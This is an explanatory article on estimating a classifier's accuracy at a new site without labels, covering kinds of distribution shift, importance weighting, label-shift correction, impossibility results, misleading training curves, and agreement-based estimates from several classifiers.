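# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without test labels, and how training curves can mislead

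## The problem of measuring accuracy when labels are missing

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam for an email, or tumour or no tumour for a microscope image. Its accuracy is the share of inputs for which it picks the right class. Measuring it requires the right answers, called labels, which for medical images come from specialists or laboratory tests. Developers pay for a batch of labels while they build a classifier, but most of the inputs it receives once it is in use have no labels.

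Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from the classifier, the old labelled examples and the new unlabelled inputs. Developers make a related inference during training, when they plot the classifier's accuracy over time and use the curve to predict its accuracy on data they have not yet collected.

### Accuracy belongs to a distribution

Suppose a classifier learns to spot tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from hospital A, and hospital B then installs it. Each hospital produces pairs (x, y), an image x and its correct label y, according to some probability distribution P. The accuracy of a classifier f is an expected value over that distribution:

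acc(f, P) = E[ 1{f(x) = y} ], with (x, y) ~ P

Here 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the same definition in terms of error, which is one minus accuracy. A developer cannot observe the expected value directly but can estimate it by keeping some labelled images out of training and calculating the fraction that the classifier gets right. For a fixed classifier, this sample average is an unbiased estimate of acc(f, P), where P is the distribution that produced the images.

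Accuracy measured on labelled images from hospital A is an estimate for hospital A only. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such an estimate is no longer valid once the distribution changes. Labelling another thousand images at hospital A would make the estimate there more precise but leave accuracy at hospital B as uncertain as before. Differences in how hospitals collect and process images can lower a model's accuracy at a new site. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmark datasets, tests this with tissue patches from five hospitals, using separate hospitals for training and testing.

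Hospital A's labelled images are the source data, and hospital B's unlabelled images are the target data. Held-out accuracy, also called in-distribution or validation accuracy, is accuracy on labelled source data kept out of training. Target accuracy, the quantity to estimate, is the share of hospital B's images that the classifier labels correctly. A distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions.

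Medical studies often report only held-out accuracy. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* notes that developers of chest X-ray models typically test on images from the same population as the training images. When researchers test models on outside data, the scores usually drop. Hahlbohm, Starke and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of a top-ranked model*, cite a review in which 81% of the algorithms did worse on such data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking of the cases.

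### How hospital B can differ from hospital A

Hospital B might treat older patients than hospital A, so some kinds of image would be more common there. An image that indicates a tumour at A would still indicate one at B. This is covariate shift, in which the frequency of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. "Cat" still means the same thing, but accuracy may fall because the classifier wasn't trained on cartoons. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) call covariate shift caused by a change of patients "population shift". They use a separate term, "acquisition shift", for a change of scanner, because a different scanner produces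 a different image of the same anatomy.

Or hospital B might see fewer tumours. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, and accuracy on the target data can rise. Hahlbohm and colleagues tested a model that looks for pulmonary embolisms, clots in the arteries of the lung, on 1,038 scans from their own hospital, about half of which showed a clot. The model got 88.7% right. They then kept every scan without a clot and randomly discarded scans with one until only 5% of the remaining scans showed a clot. Accuracy rose to 94.1% with the same model, because it had correctly classified 97% of the scans without a clot but 80% of those with one, and most of the remaining scans had no clot.

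A third possibility is that the pathologists at hospital B use different criteria for what counts as a tumour. The probability of each label given the input then changes, which is called concept shift. This is the hardest kind of shift to deal with when labels are missing. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which every label flips but the inputs stay the same. With two classes, a classifier that was 97% accurate at hospital A would be 3% accurate at hospital B, even though the unlabelled images would look no different.

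Hospitals rarely differ in only one respect. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* found all five of the shifts in Castro and colleagues' scheme relevant to its three sources of mammograms. At Emory, 27 of 103 cases were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke, where the model came from, and 447 of 449 in the third dataset. The patients also differed in age, and Emory had a higher proportion of Black patients than the training set.

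Many correction methods assume a particular kind of shift, so it would help to know which kind is present. But according to *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), the kind of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data, and Garg and colleagues proved that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind. The assumption therefore has to come from outside the images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), for instance, uses the usual setup of labelled source images, unlabelled target images and a trained model, and considers only covariate shift.

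### What can stand in for the labels

Most classifiers output a probability for each class and predict the class with the highest one. That highest probability is the classifier's confidence. It can be computed without labels, so it is the obvious quantity to use for estimating accuracy.

A classifier's average confidence estimates its accuracy if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that the predictions it makes with confidence c are right a fraction c of the time. (*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also defines a stricter property, under which the probabilities for all the classes are correct for each input, but estimating accuracy doesn't require it.) Suppose hospital B runs 1,000 images through the classifier, which labels 600 with confidence 0.95 and 400 with confidence 0.70. If the classifier is calibrated at hospital B, about 570 of the first group and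 280 of the second are right, so target accuracy is about 85%. If the true accuracy turns out to be 79%, the estimation error, which is the absolute difference between estimated and true target accuracy, is 6 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the classifier is calibrated at hospital B. Calibration, like accuracy, depends on the data distribution and takes labels to check, so using average confidence replaces one unmeasured property with another. Garg and colleagues observe that deep networks calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated on a new domain.

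Hospital B could also use agreement as a stand-in for accuracy, by running a second classifier over the same images and recording how often the two predict the same label. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. But they may also agree because both made the same mistake, and the hospital can't tell how often that happens from the agreement rate without a further assumption. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods based on confidence and on agreement, as well as methods that measure how far the target inputs are from the training inputs.

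### What a few labels buy

A simple alternative to all of these methods is to ask a pathologist at hospital B to label some images picked at random. If true accuracy is a, the fraction correct among n random images has variance a(1 − a)/n. At 80% accuracy and 100 labels, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 8 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so with 400 labels it is about 4 points. For a margin of 1 point, *Generalization in Classification* puts the number of labels needed at 10,000 in the worst case, when accuracy is near 50%, and at about 15,000 using an inequality that holds for any sample size.

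The error from labeling a random sample is the standard for judging every label-free method. Benchmark studies, however, tend to report a method's average estimation error, which is smaller than a 95% margin. The average error of a random sample is about 0.8 standard deviations, so at 80% accuracy it is about 3.2 points with 100 labels and 1.6 points with 400. A label-free method with an average error of 3 points is therefore about as accurate as labeling 100 random examples, and one with an average error of 8 points is equivalent to labeling far fewer.

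The comparison also leaves out an advantage of labels. A labelled random sample from hospital B gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy under any kind of shift, including concept shift, provided the pathologist applies hospital B's own criteria. An average error from a benchmark holds for shifts like those in the benchmark. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predicting a set of possible labels with a guaranteed hit rate for each class. If the shift can be anything, a labelled audit of the target is sufficient, but source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not.

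The simple formula is unreliable in small samples. If a classifier gets 30 out of 30 images right, the formula gives an implausible margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using such margins with fewer than a few hundred examples. In tests reported in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), two older formulas, the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, did best on right-or-wrong data. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 89% to 100%.

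### Training curves and how they mislead

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps. Each step uses a batch of training examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Castro and colleagues describe the usual way to divide labelled data: a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for monitoring progress during training, and a test set that stays untouched until training is over. The training curve shows accuracy on the training set over time, and the validation curve shows accuracy on held-out data. Researchers who study training itself often plot a test curve too.

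During training, the developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, and commonly ends up using the one with the best validation score. That score tends to slightly overstate the checkpoint's performance, because the best of many scores on the same validation set is partly due to luck.

The spacing of checkpoints limits what anyone can later learn about a training run. Developers measure a language model's training by the number of tokens, or word fragments, it has processed. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the open model OLMo-3-7B comes with a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens and Apertus-8B with one about every 210 billion. If an ability disappeared and came back between two saved checkpoints, the released checkpoints would not show the change.

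A curve can be accurate at every point and still lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. The most basic mistake is to look only at training accuracy. A program that memorizes its training images and their labels scores 100% on those images but can only guess at new ones. Neural networks can end up in a similar state late in training. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) saw test accuracy collapse while training accuracy stayed perfect. Developers with spare labelled data can avoid this mistake by also checking a validation curve.

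Accuracy on properly held-out data can also mislead when the test conditions are too easy. One clear example comes from adversarial training, which aims to make image classifiers withstand attacks, tiny pixel changes computed to cause a wrong answer. Strong attacks refine the change over many steps and are slow to compute, so a faster method trains on a single-step attack. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed such a run. Within one epoch, accuracy on validation images under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still withstood the single-step attack. When Pan repeated the run with closely spaced checkpoints, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse, and accuracy under a weak three-step attack climbed to 86%. A developer watching only those two curves would have thought training was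 going well.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that accuracy under the weak attack jumps on both training and test images as accuracy under the strong attack falls. For that reason, it treats the problem as overfitting to the attack, distinct from ordinary overfitting. Holding out more images would not have helped, but running the strong attack on the images already set aside would. This takes computing time but no new labels.

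That remedy doesn't work when the validation set comes from the source distribution and accuracy drops outside it. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo3-32B, a larger relative of the model above, a few solved sums whose answers were 1, 2 and 3, in that order, followed by a new sum whose answer was 8. A model that continues the sequence replies 4. On problems of this sort, the checkpoint at 2.17 trillion tokens scored 81%, the one at 2.19 trillion scored 0%, and the one at 2.21 trillion scored 81.7%. Accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable across training.

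Validation loss can also hide differences between separate runs. *ATMA* (2026) reports three training runs of one language model that finished with validation losses of 2.8126, 2.8128 and 2.8160 on inputs of about two thousand tokens. (Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.) On inputs of 256 thousand tokens, the same runs had losses of 10.77, 9.90 and 4.07. Validation loss was therefore almost no guide to performance on long inputs, and anyone who chose the run with the lowest validation loss would have passed over the one that did best on them.

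In the hospital example, the validation curve from hospital A stays high and level while accuracy at hospital B may rise or fall. To see those changes, the developer needs images from hospital B. If the images have no labels, the developer has to estimate accuracy at B separately for each checkpoint, so choosing a checkpoint requires measuring accuracy without labels. Using the curve from A to predict accuracy at B is one way to do this, and it assumes that accuracy carries over unchanged. Average confidence and agreement rely on other assumptions, but they also infer accuracy on unseen data from a measurement of something else.

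## Proofs about one classifier: what unlabelled data can and cannot determine

Any method of estimating accuracy without labels needs assumptions of this kind, because a classifier can be more accurate at one hospital than at another even when both produce the same unlabelled images.

### The same images, two accuracies

Suppose hospital A's tumour classifier uses a single feature, cell density, which it scores as high or low. It predicts a tumour whenever the density is high. Half of the hospital's images show a tumour, and the density is high in 90% of those images and in 30% of the rest. The classifier is therefore right on 90% of the images with a tumour and 70% of those without, which gives it a source accuracy of 80%.

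The feature is high in 60% of hospital A's images but in 78% of hospital B's. Because the feature takes only two values, that 78% is all hospital B can learn from unlabelled images, however many it collects.

Under covariate shift, hospital B's patients might be older and more likely to have dense tissue, but an image with a given score would be as likely to show a tumour as at hospital A. At hospital A, 75% of the images with a high score show a tumour and 87.5% of those with a low score do not. Accuracy at hospital B would then be 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

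Hospital B may instead see more tumours that look the same as hospital A's, which would be label shift. If a share q of its images show a tumour, the feature is high in 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) of all its images, which equals 0.78 when q is 0.8. Accuracy would then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

| Share of hospital B's images | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| High score, tumour (right) | 58.5% | 72% |
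| High score, no tumour (wrong) | 19.5% | 6% |
| Low score, tumour (wrong) | 2.75% | 8% |
| Low score, no tumour (right) | 19.25% | 14% |
| Accuracy | 77.75% | 86% |

So accuracy has either fallen by about 2 points or risen by 6. An estimate halfway between the two would be off by about 4 points either way. More unlabelled images would not improve it, but a few labels would. If a pathologist labelled 50 of hospital B's low-scoring images, they would find no tumour in about 44 under covariate shift and about 32 under label shift.

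Using average confidence does not solve this problem. A classifier calibrated at hospital A would be 75% confident on high scores and 87.5% confident on low ones, so its average confidence at hospital B would be 77.75%. Anyone who reports that figure as the accuracy there has assumed covariate shift, perhaps without noticing.

Unlabelled data can occasionally rule out an explanation. Label shift alone could never push the share of high scores above 90% or below 30%, so a share of 95% would mean something else had changed. Covariate shift, however, is compatible with any share.

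### The general result

Garg and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Their result concerns a researcher who knows the full source distribution, including labels, and exactly how often each input occurs in the target data. The target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if these facts, together with the researcher's assumptions about the shift, leave only one possible value for it. According to their Proposition 1, this happens if and only if the same facts and assumptions determine the probability of each label given each target input.

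One direction is easy to prove. If only one set of label probabilities is possible, the researcher can calculate any classifier's accuracy by working out how often it is right on each input and averaging over the target inputs.

For the other direction, take two classes and suppose that two sets of label probabilities, p and p′, both fit everything the researcher knows. Write p(x) and p′(x) for the probability that input x is positive. They differ on some inputs that occur in the target data. Now build a classifier f that predicts negative wherever p(x) is larger than p′(x), and positive wherever it is smaller. On each of these inputs f is wrong more often under p than under p′, and the gap is exactly the difference between the two probabilities. Averaging over the target inputs gives

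error of f under p − error of f under p′ = E[ |p(x) − p′(x)| ]

which is greater than zero. The classifier therefore has two possible accuracies, and nothing the researcher knows favours either.

As a corollary, no estimation method works for every shift. A method returns the same estimate whenever it is given the same data, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. A method that is correct under covariate shift will give an estimate of 77.75% for hospital B even if the true accuracy is 86%.

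The proof chooses the classifier to suit p and p′, so it does not show that every classifier's accuracy is impossible to determine. Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves. Their conclusion that the covariate-shift and label-shift errors differ for every classifier is too strong, and results from a sign mistake at the end of their derivation. If the source classes are balanced and the classifier splits the inputs halfway between the two curves, it is equally accurate on both classes, and both assumptions give the same target accuracy. The corollary still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the answers differ, such as the tumour classifier.

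The same obstacle arises in estimating how common each class is. In the example, 61.25% of hospital B's images show a tumour under covariate shift and 80% under label shift. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, calls this problem ill-posed in general, because without target labels we cannot distinguish joint distributions of inputs and labels that have the same distribution of inputs. He adds that people usually reason about cause and effect to decide whether to assume label shift or covariate shift.

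### Reweighting under covariate shift

Once a researcher grants covariate shift, hospital A's labelled images are enough to estimate accuracy at hospital B, provided each one counts in proportion to how common its kind is there. This is importance weighting:

acc(f, target) = E[ w(x) · 1{f(x) = y} ], with (x, y) from the source and w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

The correct weight for any shift is the ratio of the joint probabilities of x and y. Each joint probability is the probability of the input times the probability of the label given the input. Under covariate shift the second factor is the same in both places, so it cancels and leaves a ratio that involves no labels. In the example, high-scoring images get a weight of 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 and low-scoring ones get 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. Correctly classified tumours make up 45% of hospital A's images and correctly classified healthy tissue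 makes up 35%, so the weighted accuracy is 0.45 × 1.3 + 0.35 × 0.55 = 77.75%, as before.

The formula works only if every kind of input that occurs in the target also occurs in the source. If hospital B has a scanner whose images are unlike any at hospital A, computing the weight for those images would require dividing by zero, and hospital A's labels contain no information about how accurate the classifier is on them.

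Rare inputs can make the estimate noisy even when the two distributions overlap. Suppose a certain kind of image makes up 1% of hospital A's data and 50% of hospital B's. Each such image gets a weight of 50, and a labelled sample of 1,000 images from hospital A contains about ten of them. Half of the estimate then depends on ten labels. If the classifier is right on 80% of such images, this alone gives the estimate a standard deviation of about 6 points, compared with 4 points for 100 labels collected at hospital B.

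The weights must also be estimated. Counting is enough for a feature with two values, but estimating how common a given image is among all possible images is hard. One alternative is to summarise each image by a few numbers and compute weights for those. Tasche shows that this works under every covariate shift only if the summary keeps all of the image's information about the label. Otherwise, the chance of each label given the summary can change from one hospital to the next even though the chance given the full image does not.

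### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

Covariate shift is often the wrong assumption for disease diagnosis. During an epidemic, a patient with a cough becomes more likely to have pneumonia, so the probability of the label given the input changes. But pneumonia still affects the lungs in the same way, as label shift assumes. In *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) likewise consider label shift reasonable where the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

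Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, start from such a case. A clinic trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. The true rate may be higher, because a classifier trained when pneumonia was rare tends to predict no pneumonia in doubtful cases.

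Their method recovers the true rate from the classifier's known mistakes. Under label shift, the images within each class look the same as before, so the classifier confuses the classes at the same rates as before. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the classifier puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let μ be the list of shares that the classifier assigns to each class on the target data, and w the list of ratios between target and source class frequencies. Then

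μ = C w, and so w = C⁻¹ μ

Both C and μ can be measured without target labels. Once the ratios are known, the researcher reweights the labelled source examples by class. In the tumour example, the ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for tumours and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for healthy tissue, and the weighted accuracy is 0.45 × 1.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 86%.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every class in the target also appear in the source and that C be invertible. The classifier may be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated. If it cannot tell two classes apart at all, however, C has no inverse and the method fails. If it can barely tell them apart, small errors grow. With two classes the calculation reduces to

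q = (c − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

where c is the share of target examples the classifier labels positive, tpr is the share of true positives it catches, and fpr is the share of true negatives it wrongly flags. In the example the denominator is 0.6, so an error of 1 point in c becomes about 1.7 points in q. With a denominator of 0.1 it would become 10 points. The error bound that Lipton and colleagues prove for any number of classes behaves in the same way, and it also grows with the size of the weights. The basic idea is older than machine learning. They trace it to a 1966 paper in epidemiology, where the "classifier" was a screening test.

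*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends the argument to groups whose class frequencies change by different amounts. If tumours become more common among hospital B's older patients but not its younger ones, the label shift assumption fails for the patients as a whole, because the mix of ages among tumour patients changes. Accuracy remains identifiable if the hospital records each patient's group and the error rates within each group stay fixed.

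### Solving for the whole table

In *A Simple Method for Classifier Accuracy Prediction under Prior Probability Shift*, Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani present LEAP, a method that solves for every entry of the target contingency table, which gives the share of examples for each combination of true and predicted class. With n classes, the table has n² entries, and label shift provides n² independent linear equations.

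With two classes there are four. The entries add up to 1. True and false positives together make up the observed share c of positive predictions. The classifier catches the same share of positives as it did on the source data. And the true positives and missed positives add up to q, which comes from the formula above. Solving these gives

accuracy = 1 + q(2·tpr − 1) − c

For hospital B this is 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.78 = 86%, and the four entries are in the label-shift column of the table. Hospital B can use the same entries to calculate other measures, such as the share of tumours among the images the classifier flags. With most methods, it would have to start again for each new measure.

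Volpi and colleagues tested LEAP on 29 small two-class datasets. From each, they drew 1,000 samples of 100 examples with randomly chosen class frequencies, so label shift held by construction. With a refined estimate of q, LEAP's average error was between 5.1 and 10.3 points, depending on the type of classifier. The best competing method, which relies on changes in confidence, had average errors between 6.2 and 11.5 points. Assuming that held-out accuracy carries over unchanged gave average errors between 8.7 and 17.4 points.

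LEAP was thus the most accurate on average, but its error for logistic regression was 5.8 points, about what a hospital would get from labelling 30 random examples. A better estimate of q would not help much, since LEAP did only a little better when given the true class frequencies. Most of the remaining error must come from the classifier's error rates, which a small validation set measures imprecisely and which vary from one sample of 100 to the next. A proof that accuracy is identifiable therefore does not guarantee a good estimate from a few hundred examples. On some datasets LEAP did worse than every competitor. In preliminary trials on 21 datasets with more than two classes, no method stood out, and none was significantly better than assuming no change.

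### When inputs and classes both change

When hospitals differ in both patients and disease rates, one option is to assume factorizable joint shift, where the weight can be any function of the input multiplied by any function of the label. Covariate shift and label shift are both special cases. Tasche finds that this assumption is too loose to identify the class frequencies without further constraints. In the tumour example, it is compatible with any accuracy from just above 22% to about 86%.

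Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a tighter compromise called sparse joint shift. The labels and a few of the features may change together in any way, but the remaining features keep the same distribution among cases with the same label and shifted features. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but among customers with the same state and outcome, the other features have the same distribution as before.

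The unchanged features serve the same purpose as the classifier's predictions do under label shift. Their distributions differ between classes, so their new frequencies show how the class proportions have changed within each state. Chen and colleagues prove that the target distribution is identifiable if the distributions of the unchanged features are linearly independent across classes, meaning that no class's distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. The researcher need not know in advance which features shifted, only an upper limit on how many. If that limit exceeds half of the features, the condition can fail, because two rival explanations might share no unchanged feature.

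In a test on COVID-19 data, they started with two age groups in which 40% of people tested positive, then raised the rate to 80% among older people and 50% among younger ones. The classifier's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a standard label-shift method estimated 26.3 and a standard covariate-shift method 1.6. Both standard methods were off by more than 10 points because each could represent only part of the change.

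That shift was designed to fit the assumption. On three datasets with real differences between states or years, the method's advantage over the label-shift method was smaller than in the COVID-19 test. One version had typical errors of 2.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, against 5.2, 3.0 and 2.1 for the label-shift method. A second version was no better than the label-shift method on the third dataset. Tasche points out that sparse joint shift includes all label shifts but not all covariate shifts, since a covariate shift may affect every feature.

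*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies another family of shifts in which inputs and labels change together, and considers fitting methods that penalise large changes. When several shifts explain the target inputs equally well, the penalty picks one of them, but it "cannot supply the missing information". Choi also describes weak identification, in which the true shift is the only exact fit but very different shifts produce input distributions too similar for the available samples to separate. A researcher can therefore get a poor estimate even with the right family of shifts and a proof that the answer is unique.

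### Older and newer impossibility results

The result of Garg and colleagues has a precursor in domain adaptation, which aims to train a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Estimating target accuracy for arbitrary classifiers is at least as hard as finding a good classifier, because a researcher who could estimate the accuracy of every candidate could keep the best one.

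In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions that seem to make the task feasible: that the source and target inputs are similar, that some classifier in the family does well on both distributions, and that the shift is a covariate shift. They proved that covariate shift and only one of the other two are not enough. As the theorems are stated in *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), for every learning algorithm and any amount of data, there is some labelling of the target for which, with probability at least one half, the algorithm's error is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing between two classes.

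In an example from the survey, evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all with label 1. A classifier that always answers 0 has 100% accuracy on the source and 0% on the target. Because the points alternate, a similarity test based on intervals finds almost no difference between the two sets. Covariate shift also holds, but only because no point is in both sets, so there is no point whose label probability could differ between them. Importance weighting excludes this case by requiring overlap, which is why it can succeed under covariate shift even though the theorems show that covariate shift alone is not enough.

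Ben David and colleagues also showed that reweighting can make a classifier less accurate. In one construction, the target inputs all come from a small region at the edge of the source data. The best simple rule for the source as a whole misclassifies everything in that region, while a rule trained on reweighted data classifies it all correctly. But if the target labels in that region are the reverse of the source labels, the first rule is perfect on the target and reweighting produces one that is always wrong there. This second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but the source labels and target inputs are identical in both cases.

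*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* applies the same kind of argument to sets of possible labels with a guaranteed hit rate for each class. Suppose two possible targets have identical inputs, which fall into regions A and B. In the first target, a certain class occurs only in A. In the second, it also occurs in B, where the classifier gives it poor scores. A method without target labels behaves identically in both cases, so to guarantee the hit rate it must list that class for many inputs in B. If the first target is the real one, those entries are wasted.

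A prediction set can thus stay valid under an unknown shift by becoming larger. Similarly, we can report a range instead of a single accuracy. If hospital B is sure that its shift is either pure covariate shift or pure label shift, it can report that the accuracy is either 77.75% or 86%. If it can rule nothing out, it can only report a range of 0% to 100%.

The paper also calculates how many target labels would supply the missing information. For K classes, the number needed to find every class's threshold to within ε is proportional to K log K / ε², if the researcher fixes the number per class in advance. Going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies that number by about 20. Measuring overall accuracy takes far fewer labels, since the margin of error of a random sample does not depend on the number of classes.

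### Are real shifts so unkind?

All of these proofs use a target distribution constructed to defeat a given method, but real targets, such as a new hospital, aren't chosen that way. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that many models do well on data quite unlike their training data, and that theories based on the distance between distributions rarely predict this. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) argues that a hardness proof from Ben David's group relies on a task that no algorithm could learn efficiently even without a shift, and therefore has no bearing on tasks that are learnable without one.

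Bhattacharjee and colleagues replace the worst case with an assumption that some way of describing the inputs makes source and target alike, so that inputs with similar descriptions have the same label in both. The learner has a list of candidate descriptions but does not know which is right. Suppose the candidates for the tumour images are cell shape and stain colour, and shape is right. If colour predicts tumours poorly at hospital A, the learner can rule it out using source data alone. If colour predicts well at hospital A but hospital B's colours are unlike any seen there, the learner can rule it out using unlabelled images from hospital B. But shape and colour may both predict well at hospital A, and hospital B's images may resemble hospital A's in both respects, while the two descriptions give different labels to some of hospital B's images. The learner can then choose between them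 only with labels from hospital B, although a few may be enough.

This reply explains the successes and is consistent with the impossibility results. On this view, something from outside the data must still link source and target, and even with that link, unlabelled data sometimes leave the question open. This ambiguity can arise from ordinary shifts, without an adversary. Hospital B's images might differ from hospital A's because its patients are older or because tumours are more common there, and the accuracies under these two explanations are more than 8 points apart. Finding out whether a given method can handle most of the shifts that occur in practice requires target labels.

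## Proofs about several classifiers: what their disagreements imply

Hospital B can run several classifiers on the same images and make an assumption about their errors instead of assuming a particular kind of shift. The oldest methods assume that the classifiers make errors independently, which lets the hospital calculate each one's accuracy from how often each pair agrees.

### Three classifiers and no labels

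Suppose three classifiers sort the images into tumour and no tumour and are right with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If their errors are independent, a mistake by one classifier does not change the chance that another is wrong on the same image. With only two labels, two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

which rearranges to

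2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

The quantity 2p − 1 is 0 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Three pairs of classifiers give three equations for three unknowns, and combining them gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Classifiers 1 and 2 then agree on 74% of the images, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The hospital sees only these agreement rates and calculates (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8 and p₁ is either 90% or 10%. The same calculation gives 80% or 20% for classifier 2 and 70% or 30% for classifier 3.

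Classifiers with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as classifiers with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so the hospital has to assume that its classifiers do better than chance. It also needs at least three classifiers, because different pairs of accuracies can produce the same agreement rate. For example, an agreement rate of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also about 85% for both.

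A simpler method treats the majority vote as the correct answer. In this example, it gives accuracies of 89%, 85% and 77%, which overestimates the two weaker classifiers. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, points out that majority voting always produces plausible figures, so users get no warning when the figures are wrong.

Now suppose classifiers 2 and 3 share some errors, perhaps because they learned from the same images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the images. If both are wrong on 12% instead, while every classifier keeps its accuracy, then 2 and 3 agree on 74% of the images rather than 62%, and the formula gives very different answers.

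| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate, independent errors | Estimate, 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The best classifier now ties for the lowest estimated accuracy, because the formula treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy. The mistake can't be detected from the three agreement rates, because three classifiers with independent errors and true accuracies of 78%, 92% and 78% would produce the same rates.

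A fourth classifier can expose the problem, since it adds three agreement rates but only one unknown, its own accuracy. If it is 80% accurate and its errors are independent of the others', no set of four accuracies with independent errors fits all six rates. Two explanations in which a pair of classifiers shares errors fit them. One is the truth, and in the other the accuracies are 78%, 92%, 78% and 71%, and classifiers 1 and 4 share errors. The hospital would know that some pair shares errors but not which pair.

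### What each method assumes

This problem arose in medicine before it arose in machine learning. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimated how often doctors make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. Their model assumes that, among patients with the same true answer, one doctor's errors are independent of another's. It lets a doctor's rate of missed illnesses differ from their rate of false alarms.

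*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes their algorithm as applied to classifiers. It starts with a guess at each example's label, such as the majority vote, and uses these guesses to estimate how often each classifier gives each answer for each true class. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each example, giving more weight to reliable classifiers, and repeats both steps until the estimates converge. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) notes that this procedure guarantees only a local maximum, meaning a solution that small changes cannot improve, though a better one may exist.

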